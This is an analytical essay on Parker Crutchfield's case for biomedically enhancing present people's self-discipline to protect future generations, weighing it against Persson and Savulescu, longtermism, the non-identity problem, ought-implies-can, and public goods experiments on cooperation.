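# Parker Crutchfield on Enhancing Present People to Protect Future Generations

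## What does Crutchfield propose, and which debate does he join?

Human enhancement means using medicine or technology to raise people's abilities above what ordinary health requires. Bioethicists have long argued about drugs for memory and hormones for height. Since about 2008 they have also debated whether people could, and should, use such means to become better at doing what they ought to do. One reason to want this is the welfare of people who do not exist yet, and Parker Crutchfield, a bioethicist at Western Michigan University's medical school, bases his case on that reason.

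In *Protecting Future Generations by Enhancing Current Generations* (2023), Crutchfield argues that living adults have a moral duty to protect future generations, that hardly anyone has the self-discipline to meet it, and that the living should therefore undergo enhancement. His examples are climate change and pandemics. The essay is chapter 21 of a bioethics handbook, Jotterand and Ienca's *The Routledge Handbook of the Ethics of Human Enhancement*.

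### The argument step by step

Crutchfield begins with harm that people cause together, though each contributes little. One person's steak or car journey makes no noticeable difference to the climate, but billions of them warm the planet. Someone who skips a vaccine mainly risks their own health, but when many people skip it, disease spreads. He expects most adults alive today to die of ordinary causes well before 2100, and their children and later descendants to bear more of the hunger, displacement and natural disasters.

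1. Living people, taken together, have a duty to protect future generations, because the welfare of those generations is vulnerable to what the living do.
2. The living can meet this duty only through collective action that they keep up over time. Each public defection, meaning each visible failure to do one's part, encourages others to drop out as well.
3. Almost nobody has enough self-discipline for that. Self-discipline here is the capacity to keep up a behaviour that one already judges right and has the motivation to perform.
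4. Nobody has an obligation to do what they are unable to do, a principle that philosophers shorten to "ought implies can". So either the duty lapses or people's abilities must change.
5. Giving up the duty would cost too much. The living should therefore raise their self-discipline, and since education and social reform cannot raise it far enough, they need a biomedical enhancement.

Crutchfield accepts that stopping at the fourth step would excuse people from protecting future generations, because doing so is too far beyond their present abilities. They could eat meat, burn petrol and fly to conferences "with no moral qualms". He thinks this result is unacceptable, and it is his main reason for wanting to change what people can do.

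### What counts as moral enhancement

Moral enhancement is any intervention meant to make people morally better or better able to do what they ought to do, such as a school lesson on fairness. Moral bioenhancement uses biological means, such as a drug or a genetic change. It is a late addition to the list of human enhancements. The standard examples in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* include cosmetic surgery, steroids for athletes and drugs that improve mood or memory.

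Giving growth hormone to a child whose body makes too little of it is treatment, while giving it to a healthy child to make her taller is enhancement. Crutchfield applies this distinction to self-discipline. Nearly everyone has too little of it for the task he has in mind, so the shortage is normal rather than a disease, and a drug that corrected it would be an enhancement. He classes the drug as a moral bioenhancement because it would help people meet an obligation. He concedes that there is no obvious candidate for such a drug.

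The proposal follows on from Crutchfield's earlier book, *Moral Enhancement and the Public Good* (2021), in which he argued that everyone should receive a substance that makes them a better person, because humans as they are cannot prevent the suffering that comes with collective risks such as pandemics and climate change. The 2023 chapter does not rule out compulsory enhancement, or even covert enhancement, which people would receive without knowing it.

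### Persson and Savulescu's older case

The idea that humanity's future may depend on moral enhancement comes mainly from the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu. They first argued for it in 2008, as a warning about drugs and implants that would make people cleverer. Their critic John Harris summarized their argument in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011). They claim that causing great harm is much easier than conferring an equal benefit, and that science, which cleverer people would speed up, lets ever smaller groups kill millions with nuclear or biological weapons. Even if only a tiny fraction of people want to do so, the Earth's population is large enough to include some of them. Persson and Savulescu concluded that until effective moral enhancement exists, faster scientific progress is in one respect a change for the worse.

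Harris found the claim about harm absurd, but Persson and Savulescu defended it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) with an everyday example. Most drivers in a city could kill several people on any day by ploughing into a crowd. Hardly any of them ever get the chance to save as many people single-handedly, because those people would have to be in danger and the driver would have to be able to remove the danger. Harris pointed to vaccination, which can save at least as many lives as the disease would have taken. Persson and Savulescu replied that the smallpox campaign took ten years and had to reach every country, whereas someone who released a modified virus in every major airport could kill hundreds of millions much faster.

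A general point about complex systems underlies these cases. A life, like a house of cards, depends on countless conditions, so a killer can take away all the good it would have contained by removing just one of them. A rescuer keeps one condition in place, but cannot claim credit for all of that good because it also depends on the other conditions.

Charity looks like a counterexample to the claim that harming is easier than helping, and Persson and Savulescu accept that most people in rich countries could each save some 1,350 lives by donating over a lifetime. They answer that donors can do this only because the world is so unequal and because others have already built efficient aid agencies. Equally efficient "harm agencies" would let the same donors kill even more cheaply. That is probably true, but the imbalance then depends partly on which institutions a society builds, and people can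 change institutions without changing their own psychology.

The worst possible harm is what Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *The Duty to be Morally Enhanced*, call ultimate harm, which they define as "making worthwhile life forever impossible on this planet". A war that killed billions but left survivors who could rebuild a decent life would not meet this definition. They think humans first became able to cause ultimate harm in the middle of the twentieth century, with nuclear weapons. There is no equivalent benefit, because nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will go on forever.

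The 2008 argument concentrated on the malicious few. Persson and Savulescu's *Unfit for the Future* (2012) gives equal weight to ordinary voters and consumers, and this part of their case is closest to Crutchfield's. For most of their history, humans lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their immediate surroundings. Persson and Savulescu infer that evolution fitted human morality to those conditions. People care about family, friends and anyone they see suffering, and they mistrust strangers. Their sympathy hardly grows when the number of sufferers rises from one to a hundred. They feel relief when a painful operation is postponed by a day, which shows how much weight they give the near future. They also feel little responsibility for harm they cause jointly with many others.

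All of these limits apply to climate change. In a magazine summary of the book, also titled *Unfit for the future*, Savulescu and Persson (2012) compare the problem to a village pasture. A herdsman who grazes fewer cattle gains nothing unless enough of the others do the same, so if the herdsmen do not trust each other, they ruin the pasture and starve. With billions of polluters, there is less trust and free-riders are harder to spot.

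Savulescu and Persson also do not expect democracy to solve the problem. According to a well-known theorem, if each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority in a large electorate is almost certain to be right. They argue that, by the same reasoning, the majority is almost certain to be wrong about climate policy if partiality makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right.

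Their remedy is to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they regard as the biologically based core of morality. They would keep moral education but doubt that it can work fast enough. In *Moral Enhancement as a Possible Way Out*, a chapter of the same book, Persson and Savulescu (2012) observe that moral improvement in the 2,500 years since the first great moral teachers has fallen far short of technological progress. The comparison is loose, since no common scale measures the two. They grant that beliefs about race and sex have improved, but object that conduct lags behind belief and that each generation has to start its moral training afresh. They hope that drugs or genetic engineering could help people take moral beliefs to heart sooner, but admit that the research is at a very early stage and may never succeed.

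### The link to longtermism

Greaves and colleagues describe longtermism, roughly, as the view that improving the long-term future is among the most important moral tasks people now have. It concerns the next thousands or millions of years, whereas familiar appeals about the climate concern the next few decades or perhaps the next century. The philosopher William MacAskill defended the view in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) and was optimistic about that future. Persson and Savulescu (2024), in *On the prospects of longtermism*, replied that his optimism was unjustified, at least while human nature stays as it is.

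MacAskill is optimistic about the future because he thinks people sometimes do good simply because it is good but rarely do bad things simply because they are bad. He infers that the best possible future is much likelier than the worst. Persson and Savulescu accept this asymmetry in motives but reject what he infers from it. Even if the very best future is likelier than the very worst, some moderately bad future may be likelier than either. People can also do great and often irreversible damage without terrible motives, when they pursue small benefits for themselves and their families and harm others as a means, as a side effect, or by mistake. Because harming is easier than benefiting, mistakes will tend to make things worse. Persson and Savulescu do not estimate how often self-interested action would end in catastrophe, so their argument weakens one reason for optimism but does not show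 that the future will probably be bad.

Persson and Savulescu then turn to what MacAskill calls value lock-in, an event after which one set of values persists for an extremely long time. If longtermist values were locked in, the prospects for a good future would clearly improve. But those values would first have to become a leading ideal worldwide, which Persson and Savulescu think unlikely while people remain partial to themselves and those close to them. They cite MacAskill's own admission that it is hard to be moved by an abstract ideal about people whom nobody living will meet, and that he took a long time to come round to it. They conclude that longtermism needs moral enhancement, and perhaps cognitive enhancement as well.

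This is the most explicit link between the two debates, though the inference is open to question. Persson and Savulescu illustrate lock-in with the early Christians, whose attitudes to practices such as infanticide became fixed for well over a millennium, and no biological change caused this. They therefore have to show that concern for remote generations is much harder to spread than those attitudes were. The remoteness of those generations gives some reason to think so, but it does not show that only enhancement could spread this concern.

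Crutchfield is mostly concerned with today's children and the generations just after them, and he holds that the living owe each successive generation less than the one before. He does not invoke longtermism, and his argument needs neither its time scale nor the threat of ultimate harm. Like Persson and Savulescu, he thinks ordinary human psychology keeps the living from meeting their obligations to future generations.

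### What Crutchfield changes

Earlier authors disagreed about which part of that psychology to improve. In *Moral Enhancement*, Thomas Douglas (2008) defined the aim as giving people better motives, and set aside other definitions, such as making people behave more morally. Persson and Savulescu chose altruism and the sense of justice. Others proposed raising intelligence, hoping this would improve people's moral judgments.

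Crutchfield assumes for the sake of argument that people already have the right judgments and motives. An academic might judge that she ought to stop flying, care about the people whom climate change will hurt, and give up air travel for two years, but then book a flight to a conference on another continent. She already has the judgment and concern that a sharper mind or more empathy would give her. On Crutchfield's account, she lacks the discipline to carry on, and her colleagues become less willing to stay at home themselves when they see her go. Most people, he says, lack the right judgments and motives too, which strengthens the case for enhancing people.

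Whether a drug for self-discipline would count as moral enhancement depends on whose definition one uses. In their 2017 paper, Persson and Savulescu reserve the term for whatever strengthens a person's disposition to try to do what is right for its own sake. On this definition, swimming lessons do not make someone morally better, because they improve only her chance of saving a drowning child once she tries. Traits such as conscientiousness and steadfastness, the closest on their list to self-discipline, qualify only "in a wider sense".

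Crutchfield disagrees with Persson and Savulescu about why people fail to do what they know to be right, not just about the label. Persson and Savulescu think these people's moral motivation is too weak to overpower selfish and partial impulses. They would say the academic did not care enough when the invitation came. Crutchfield's proposal requires that she could have cared enough and still booked the flight.

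## Why would present people owe protection to future ones?

The case for enhancement depends on the claim that living people owe something to future people. Crutchfield starts with the example of a bomb-maker who buries a small bomb under a toddlers' playground and sets it to go off in ten years. It will kill or maim children who do not exist when he buries it, yet burying it is plainly wrong. The obvious explanation is that he breaks the duty not to harm, which everyone owes to everyone and which forbids making others worse off. On this view, people who routinely eat meat or drive a car that uses a lot of fuel are helping to build a much larger bomb. Crutchfield finds the comparison plausible, but two difficulties lead him to look for a different duty.

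### Two problems for a duty not to harm

The non-identity problem arises when a policy also changes who is born, because it then seems to make none of the people later born worse off. Crutchfield borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which living people can either use up natural resources or conserve them. If they use them up, they live more comfortably, but people a few centuries later live much worse. The choice also affects where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A couple who conceive a month later have a different child, from a different egg and sperm. These differences multiply until nobody alive would have existed if the resources had been conserved.

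A woman born in 2300 into the depleted world might have a life that is hard but worth living. She would never have existed if her predecessors had conserved resources, so depletion does not make her worse off. If harming people means making them worse off, depletion does not harm her or anyone else alive in 2300. Depletion still seems wrong, but a duty not to harm does not explain why.

This problem doesn't arise in the playground case. Burying a bomb has almost no effect on which children are born over the next ten years, so the injured toddlers would still have existed without the bomb, and they would have been unhurt. The problem also doesn't arise for today's children, whom Crutchfield counts among the main victims of climate change. A duty not to harm covers them. That duty becomes doubtful only for later generations, as more and more people owe their existence to present choices.

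The other difficulty is that each person contributes so little. Following Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, Crutchfield points out that a driver whose driving does not affect the outcome has plausibly harmed nobody.

### The duty to protect

Everyone has a duty not to harm Crutchfield's children, but a stranger has no duty to install their car seats or keep bleach out of their reach. Crutchfield has that duty because he is their father. It is a duty to protect, which arises from a particular relationship and requires one person to shield another from risk. He identifies four ways it differs from the duty not to harm.

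- **Outcome.** A father lets go of his son's hand on a busy road. The boy darts off, the cars swerve and both reach the other side. The boy is no worse off, so his father has not harmed him, but has still failed to protect him.
- **Omissions.** The father's fault lies in what he did not do. The duty not to harm mainly forbids acts, whereas people usually breach the duty to protect by neglecting something.
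- **Relation.** Everyone owes everyone the duty not to harm. Only someone in the right relation to a person has a duty to protect them.
- **Unknown beneficiaries.** A ship's captain must check the lifeboats before anyone has bought a ticket. If she does not, she fails her future passengers, whoever they turn out to be.

Many philosophers think people acquire special duties to protect others by agreeing to them, but nobody has agreed to protect future generations. Crutchfield therefore adopts the vulnerability model. In *Protecting the Vulnerable* (1985), the political philosopher Robert Goodin argues that we owe protection to those whose interests are vulnerable to our actions, in proportion to that vulnerability. He thinks this explains our duties to family and friends and also extends our responsibilities to strangers and later generations.

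An online essay on the book, *The Vulnerability Principle*, stresses that vulnerability in this sense is a relation between a person and a particular agent who has the power to cause or prevent a particular threat to them. That agent owes the duty to protect, whether or not they consented to it. Parents must protect a child they did not plan, and adults must protect their elderly parents. The duty is stronger the more the other person's interests depend on the agent and the more the agent is able to do. Someone alone beside a pond where a child is drowning therefore has a very strong duty to help, while someone far away, with many others closer to the child, has a weaker one. Crutchfield concludes that the present generation owes later generations protection because its conduct will do much to determine how they live.

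### Does this escape the non-identity problem?

Crutchfield says people can breach a duty to protect someone merely by exposing them to an unacceptable risk. On this view, an act can wrong people without harming them, so he sees no need to compare a future person's life with how it would otherwise have gone.

Climate policy differs from the captain's case because it affects who is born. Checking the lifeboats does not change who boards, so the passengers would have been safer if the captain had checked them, just as the boy would have been safer holding his father's hand. The woman born in 2300 would not have been safer under conservation, because she would not have existed. Talking about risk instead of harm does not remove this difficulty. It also affects the vulnerability model, since *The Vulnerability Principle* quotes Goodin as defining vulnerability as "essentially a matter of being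 under threat of harm". If depletion cannot harm the woman, it is unclear how she was ever vulnerable to it.

The philosopher Caspar Hare offers a better analogy than the captain, and Boonin (2019) discusses it at length in *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*. Tess, a safety official, introduces rules that make car accidents less severe but also change who has them. Jill suffers a minor injury under the new rules, but under the old ones Jack would have suffered a serious injury instead. Tess has made things worse for Jill but better for "whoever ends up in an accident", and she plausibly owes her duty to people under that description. The living might likewise owe protection to whoever is alive in 2300.

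Boonin rejects the analogy. He thinks Tess's duty is to minimize harm to whoever has an accident, and someone who would otherwise never have existed has not been harmed. He also thinks she has the duty because she accepted the job, as a captain does. If having a role were enough, a doctor opening a practice would owe the best outcome to "my patients", whoever they turned out to be, and so should choose healthy ones. Defenders of Goodin can answer that parents have a duty to protect an unplanned child even though they never agreed to. But they owe that duty to a particular child, and it does not show that anyone must arrange for better-off people to be born instead of worse-off ones.

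A further question is who would have a complaint. In Boonin's main example, Wilma can conceive a blind child, Pebbles, now, or take pills for two months and then conceive a different, sighted child. Rahul Kumar suggests that by conceiving Pebbles, Wilma violates a right of "her child", whichever child that is, to have its interests given proper weight. Boonin replies that if the right belongs to Pebbles, Wilma has done as well by Pebbles as she could. If it belongs to the position of "Wilma's child", which either child could fill, he argues that it belongs to something with no interests and so no rights. He also sees no reason to think Pebbles has a right concerning how Wilma fills that position, and Pebbles would presumably waive such a right anyway, since she exists only because Wilma did not respect it.

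Crutchfield cites Boonin's 2014 book when he suggests that wronging without harming offers a solution to the non-identity problem, but Boonin argues against that solution and accepts that Wilma does nothing wrong. Gardner's review of the book, *The Non-Identity Problem and the Ethics of Future People*, lists apparent ways to wrong someone without harming them, such as violating their rights or treating them with disrespect. Boonin holds that none of these exceptions applies to Wilma.

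Other philosophers are more hopeful. Hurley and Weinberg, in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?*, blame the difficulty on theories that treat every moral reason as a reason to bring about the best state of affairs. They argue that a theory based on the moral significance of each person, regardless of outcomes, can explain how people in these cases have been wronged. Gardner proposes changing the definition of harm, so that an act harms Pebbles if it causes her blindness and she would be better off existing without the blindness. Boonin objects that, under this definition, all parents harm their children by conceiving them mortal or without X-ray vision. If Gardner is right, though, Crutchfield did not need to abandon the duty not to harm.

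Gardner also points out that there can be a moral reason against an act that is not wrong overall. The living would then have some reason to conserve resources even if Boonin is right. But other considerations can outweigh that reason, and Crutchfield needs a duty strong enough to justify enhancing people.

Crutchfield has therefore not shown that the duty to protect avoids the non-identity problem, and he says he offers no "vigorous defense" of the point. The rest of his argument does not depend on this point, because a duty not to harm would require the same sustained cooperation. He needs some strong duty to future people, and the interests of children already alive justify at least part of one.

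### A duty that "we" have and "I" do not

The problem of negligible contributions reappears under the vulnerability model. Crutchfield admits that if he vanished tomorrow, global warming would continue with no discernible difference, so future people are hardly vulnerable to him, though they are highly vulnerable to living people as a group. He concludes that living people have a duty to protect them collectively but not individually.

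The idea that a moral demand can fall on a group but on none of its members has some independent support. Mogensen (2019), in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?*, asks whether people may care less about later generations because those generations are less closely related to them. In one of his examples, Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger are drowning, and the two mothers can save exactly two of them, but only by acting together. Together, the mothers have most reason to save their own children, but Hiroko, considered individually, has no reason to prefer Nadezhda's daughter to the stranger.

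Two women at the water's edge can agree on a plan, but living humans have no shared way of making decisions, so Mogensen doubts that humanity can act as a single agent. The states that signed the UN climate convention are a better candidate because they can make decisions at their annual conferences. If the duty falls on them, treaties and laws seem a more natural place to start than each citizen's self-discipline. Mogensen also leaves open whether members of a group must do their part in whatever the group has most reason to do. Crutchfield sets aside how a collective duty is divided, though his remedy applies to individuals.

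Crutchfield connects individuals to the duty through defection. He argues that one person's emissions may not matter, but one defector "can sink the whole enterprise". This is hard to reconcile with the claim that individuals have no duty. If a single conference flight could cause the joint effort to collapse, the traveller would have great power over future people's welfare, and by Goodin's principle she would have a duty of her own. If an effort by billions can survive one flight, she may have no individual duty, but the effort does not require flawless discipline from everyone.

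Crutchfield calls future people "indirectly vulnerable" to individuals, which suggests that one person could affect them by influencing what others do. If each visible defection from a collective effort to protect them made others slightly more likely to drop out, each person would have a small duty not to defect. The strength of that duty would depend on how people react when others defect.

### A duty that weakens with time

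Crutchfield thinks the duty weakens with each generation because people hundreds of years from now are less vulnerable to the living than the next generation is. He counts this as an advantage of the vulnerability model, because most people think the duty weakens this way and other accounts of special duties struggle to explain why.

Longtermists disagree. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021), in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that the importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. They say one should save two people from torture in a hundred years rather than one person in ten years. They estimate that even a 0.1% chance that humanity survives for another billion years, with ten billion people living in each century, gives an expected 100 trillion future people. If all of them count equally, effects more than a century away will often matter most.

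Some philosophers defend giving priority to people nearer in time. Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency and special obligations*, imagines someone in a bunker who can disarm only one of two missiles, one that will kill 5,000 people in five days and one that will kill 6,000 in seventy years. Many people he asked would stop the earlier one, and he argues that closeness in time itself strengthens the duty to save. He admits that almost all philosophers who write on the subject disagree. Survey evidence is mixed. In a 2003 study by Shane Frederick that Lloyd discusses, the median respondent treated saving 324 lives a century from now as equivalent to saving 100 this year, but 64% said that a death from pollution in a hundred years was as bad as one next year.

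Mogensen appeals to kinship instead. People may favour their children over their grandchildren, and their grandchildren over more distant descendants. For humanity as a whole, everyone in the next generation is a child, and everyone born later is a more distant descendant.

Lloyd and Mogensen both think the duty should never shrink to nothing. Lloyd observes that if its strength fell by a fixed percentage every year, saving one person today would eventually outweigh saving a billion people in the remote future. He finds this absurd, and argues that we have a general duty to save people however distant they are. Mogensen calculates that a discount of 1.5% a year would reduce a person's weight to about 1/1,710 after 500 years. Since distant descendants should not count for less than living strangers, this discount would mean valuing one of our own above 1,710 strangers alive today. He suggests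 that the weight should never fall below about 1/500.

Even if each future person counted only 1/500 as much as a living one, the 100 trillion expected future people would count as much as 200 billion living people, about 25 times the present population. A duty that weakens with time is therefore compatible with longtermism unless it weakens a great deal, which Lloyd thinks it might. On one optimistic estimate, $3,500 spent on reducing the risk of extinction from biotechnology adds 500 future lives in expectation, while the same sum spent on malaria prevention saves one life soon. If distant lives have clearly less than 1/500 of the weight of near ones, the donor should choose malaria prevention. Crutchfield gives no figure for this weight, so it is unclear how far his view departs from longtermism in practice.

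On his account, time matters only because it affects vulnerability, as it often does. Later generations can replant a forest or move a town uphill, and the generations in between share the responsibility, like the people standing closer to the pond. But some damage is permanent. Greaves and colleagues compare the world to a golf ball blown about a green until it drops into a hole and stays there. Their examples of lasting climate damage include extinct species and destroyed coral reefs. If nobody can ever restore a lost species, people in the year 3000 depend on people alive today to preserve it just as much as people in 2100 do.

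The playground bomb works the same way. A timer set for a thousand years instead of ten gives people more time to find the bomb and defuse it. If nobody could defuse it, the later toddlers would be just as vulnerable to the bomb-maker as the earlier ones, and Goodin's principle would give them equal protection. The duty Crutchfield describes should therefore weaken over time only where later people can avoid or repair the damage. For permanent damage, the duty comes much closer to longtermism than he suggests. But it then covers distant future people, whose existence depends most on present choices, and the non-identity problem is hardest to avoid for them.

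## Is self-discipline what people lack?

Suppose that living people do, together, owe later generations protection. Crutchfield thinks they are unable to provide it, and he sets out the difficulty as three claims, at least one of which must be false:

- (a) Living people have a duty to protect future generations.
- (b) At present they are unable to fulfil it.
- (c) Nobody has a duty to do what they are unable to do ("ought implies can").

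Any two of these claims rule out the remaining one. Crutchfield finds (c) plausible, and he keeps (a) because it seems wrong to him that people may use up resources however they like. That leaves (b), which he thinks is true today, so he proposes changing people to make it false. In his manuscript he writes that we must "make (b) true", but this has to be a slip, because on his account (b) is already true and the duty survives only if it becomes false.

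Some philosophers would give up (c) instead. Bradley argues in *Ought-Implies-Can in Context* that the meaning of "ought" shifts with context and that the principle is false in many contexts, so philosophers cannot rely on it in general. If he is right, the living could have a duty they are unable to fulfil. They would not need enhancement to have the duty, though they might still need enhancement to fulfil it.

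### Ability as knowledge

Crutchfield reads "can" unusually, to mean "knows enough to". This reading comes from *The Priority of the Epistemic*, in which Scheall and Crutchfield ask what "can" must mean if the principle is to guide anyone's decisions. They conclude that someone can do a thing, in the relevant sense, if they know enough, or can learn enough, to bring it about deliberately. This knowledge includes skills as well as facts. They exclude what someone could do only with luck, because almost anything can happen with luck and people cannot tell in advance when they will be lucky. On this view, a man who has no idea how to pull a drowning child out of a pond has no duty to try.

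Crutchfield treats self-discipline as a skill of this kind. He says most people don't know what they need to do for future generations, or how to change their habits and keep to the change. This describes some failures better than others. The academic who books a flight after two years without flying knows how not to book one, so she is unlike the man at the pond. At most, she doesn't know how to keep resisting such invitations year after year.

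The words "or can learn enough" mean that if people could learn the self-discipline they need, they would already be able to fulfil the duty in this sense, and (b) would be false. To establish (b), Crutchfield must therefore show both that people have too little self-discipline now and that they cannot learn enough.

### Unable or unwilling?

The political philosopher David Estlund accepts that ought implies can, but argues that people may be able to do things they cannot bring themselves to do. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy*, Estlund (2011) proposes that a person is able to do something if she would tend to succeed by trying and not giving up. In his example, Bill dumps his household rubbish by the roadside. Bill has no phobia or compulsion, but he is deeply selfish, and though he wishes he had more willpower, he cannot make himself take the rubbish to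 the dump. It would be silly for him to claim that he is therefore allowed to leave it by the road. Estlund then imagines other people queuing behind Bill with the same plea, which would excuse none of them even if the queue contained every human being.

The academic passes this test too. If she tried to stay at home and did not give up, she would succeed. So on Estlund's view, a universal shortage of willpower is no reason to accept (b). Living people may well already have the duty and be failing to fulfil it.

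Crutchfield could answer that changing one's way of life is like losing weight or overcoming substance abuse, which he cites as changes people often fail to make. Estlund sets addictions and compulsions aside, and allows that some of them might cancel a requirement. But Crutchfield regards the shortage of self-discipline as normal, so he can't easily claim an exemption meant for clinical cases.

He has a better reply, which uses Estlund's own test. Estlund says he is unable to stay awake for four days straight, because he would tend to fail even if he never gave up. People may be unable to keep a faultless record over several decades for the same reason. Someone might try sincerely, all her life, to switch off every unneeded light and still forget one now and then. She is unable to avoid every mistake, even though she is able to switch off each light. This reply rescues (b), but only if protecting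 future generations requires a faultless record.

Estlund's distinction is still disputed. Southwood argues that Estlund's objection fails, but in a way that suggests a different route to the same conclusion. Estlund (2015) defended his position against Wiens in *Reply to Wiens*.

Estlund also distinguishes between having an excuse for not meeting a requirement and not being required at all. Someone whose fear of heights stops her from crossing a glass bridge to save a life may deserve little blame, but she was still required to cross. People who try hard to live sustainably and sometimes lapse might have a similar excuse. But a person with the right concerns would still care about the duty she had failed to fulfil, so the excuse would not leave her free to live as she liked, as Crutchfield fears it would.

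### What would oblige people to become able?

If Crutchfield is right about (b) and (c), then (a) is false today, and living people have no duty to protect future generations. Enhancement would give them a new duty instead of helping them fulfil one they already had. It is unclear why they should want that, or what would oblige them to accept it. Crutchfield compares the living to a captain who sees no need to check the lifeboats yet again, but the captain is at fault because she is able to check them.

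Scheall and Crutchfield discuss a related complaint, that the man at the pond should have learned how to save a child. They answer that he should have learned only if he could have done so deliberately. On this view, people could still have a duty to gain an ability they lack, provided they know how to gain it.

Crutchfield could build on this by considering the whole course of action instead of its last step. A mother who cannot swim is moving with her children to a house beside a lake. She can protect them there by taking swimming lessons first and rescuing them later if she has to, so her duty to protect them plausibly includes taking the lessons. Likewise, if an effective drug for self-discipline existed, people could take it and then cooperate. They would be able to protect future generations even before they took it, so (b) would be false as soon as the drug was available, and the duty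 to protect could require them to take it.

This is a good answer, but it has two consequences that Crutchfield may not welcome. First, since such a drug has no obvious candidate, people could at present have at most a duty to look for one. Second, the answer also works for any other means of becoming able to protect future generations. If people know how to set up rules under which they would cooperate, they are already able to do so, and (b) is false.

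An example that Scheall and Crutchfield take from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg supports looking at rules and organisations. A foster child dies in the care of an overworked social worker with more than 150 cases, and people judge the death preventable. Goldberg thinks the social worker should have known about the danger. Scheall and Crutchfield disagree, because with that caseload she could have discovered it only by luck. If anyone failed, they say, it was the government that employed her, assuming its officials could have organised the department better. They do not propose enhancing her to handle her caseload.

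### Does one defection lead to others?

Crutchfield's argument requires a faultless record because he thinks one person's public failure to do their part discourages others. They infer that the joint effort will probably fail and that their own sacrifices will be wasted, so they hold back too, which discourages still more people. His examples of public defection include eating meat, driving instead of walking, buying anything made of plastic, using air conditioning and leaving the house lights on. He concludes that public defection "must be eliminated".

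Economists have studied such reactions in public goods games, in which each player can keep some money or put it towards something that benefits the whole group. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) put 44 students in Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens. For every token a player contributed, each of the four members received 0.4 tokens, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6. The students played only once. Each filled in a table stating how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three, from 0 to 20.

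Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30% gave nothing, regardless of what the others gave. Another 14% roughly matched the others' average up to about 10 tokens, then gave less as it rose further. Most of the conditional cooperators gave somewhat less than the others' average, and only four students matched it exactly. Fischbacher and colleagues infer that contributions will keep falling if such people play repeatedly, because most players will give less than the previous round's average.

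These results support Crutchfield's view that many people withdraw when others do, but not his diagnosis that they lack self-discipline. The students had as much time as they wanted and made their decisions in a single sitting, with no resolution to keep up for months. Those who gave nothing did so because they preferred to keep the money, not because they ran out of self-discipline. *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009), a later study of repeated play, likewise attributes the decline of cooperation to many people's wish to contribute less than others do, which self-discipline would not remove.

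The reaction to one person giving less would also be small, because the conditional cooperators responded to an average, which one person changes very little in a large group. Suppose 100 people each give 20 tokens and, in every later round, exactly match what the others gave on average in the round before. If one of them gives nothing once and then returns to matching, average contributions fall by 1% and stay there. A collapse would require something more, such as people who persistently undercut the average or a threshold below which everyone gives up.

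Fehr and Gächter (2000) observed this decline in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, a study that Crutchfield cites. They had 112 students play the same game for ten rounds at a time. Some stayed in the same group of four throughout, while others joined new groups each round. When players could not punish each other, average contributions ended at 3.2 tokens out of 20 in the fixed groups and 1.9 in the changing groups. In these rounds the players saw only their group's total contribution. In two further sessions, described in an earlier version of the paper (Fehr and Gächter 1999), players also saw what each member had given, and contributions were no different. So seeing who had defected did not make the decline worse, at least in groups this small.

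### Changing the rules instead of the people

The same students played ten rounds in which they could punish each other after seeing everyone's contributions. Each punishment point cut the target's earnings for that round by 10% and cost the punisher money too, so a purely selfish player would never have used one. But many students did, mostly against people who had given less than the rest of their group. In the final round with punishment, average contributions were 18.2 tokens in the fixed groups and 12.3 in the changing ones.

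| Average contribution in the final round (out of 20) | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Changing groups | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the fixed groups, 53% of the students gave nothing in the final round played without punishment, while 82.5% of the same students gave everything in the final round played with it. Nothing had improved their self-discipline in between. Punishment lowered the groups' total earnings at first, but from the fourth round on they earned more with it than without it. A two-hour laboratory session cannot show that fines would keep people off beef for thirty years, but it does show that people who fail to cooperate under one set of rules may cooperate almost fully under another.

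Crutchfield rejects state punishment because he thinks it would be so invasive that protecting future generations might not be worth the loss of liberty. This is plausible if the state has to stop every defection on his list, including leaving the lights on, but much less plausible for a petrol tax or a fine for breaking an emissions rule. Estlund observes that what people can bring themselves to do often depends on the threats and incentives they face. He grants that some inducements would be oppressive and wrong, but says legal coercion is not always so. Crutchfield therefore has to compare enhancement with moderate penalties as well as with a state that punishes everything.

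Voting is another alternative, and the evidence for it comes from a game closer to Crutchfield's problem. The people who suffer from defection in a public goods game can retaliate, which future generations cannot do. Hauser, Rand and colleagues (2014), in *Cooperating with the future*, therefore arranged groups of five in a sequence, like generations. Each group had a pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20. If the group took 50 units or fewer in total, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, all later groups got nothing.

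When each person decided alone, 68% took 10 units or fewer, which was their fair share. But of the 18 games that were due to continue to a second group, only 4 still had a full pool, and no full pool reached a fourth group. In most groups a minority was responsible, which supports Crutchfield's claim that a few defectors can ruin a joint effort. But each person made only one decision, so nobody had to sustain any restraint, and the defectors took too much because they chose to.

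Hauser and colleagues then had each group vote on how much to take, and gave everyone the median amount. All 20 pools lasted through every generation. The vote allowed three restrained people to overrule two greedy ones. It also reassured conditional cooperators that nobody would exploit them, and the share of people who chose 10 units or fewer rose to 88%.

However, the vote had to bind everyone. When it bound only three of the five members and the other two took what they liked, the pools fared much worse. In simulations based on participants' decisions, 84% of pools survived 15 generations under full voting, but only 1.5% did under partial voting. This is a serious problem for climate policy because no vote binds every country. Hauser and colleagues compare the Kyoto protocol to their partial vote.

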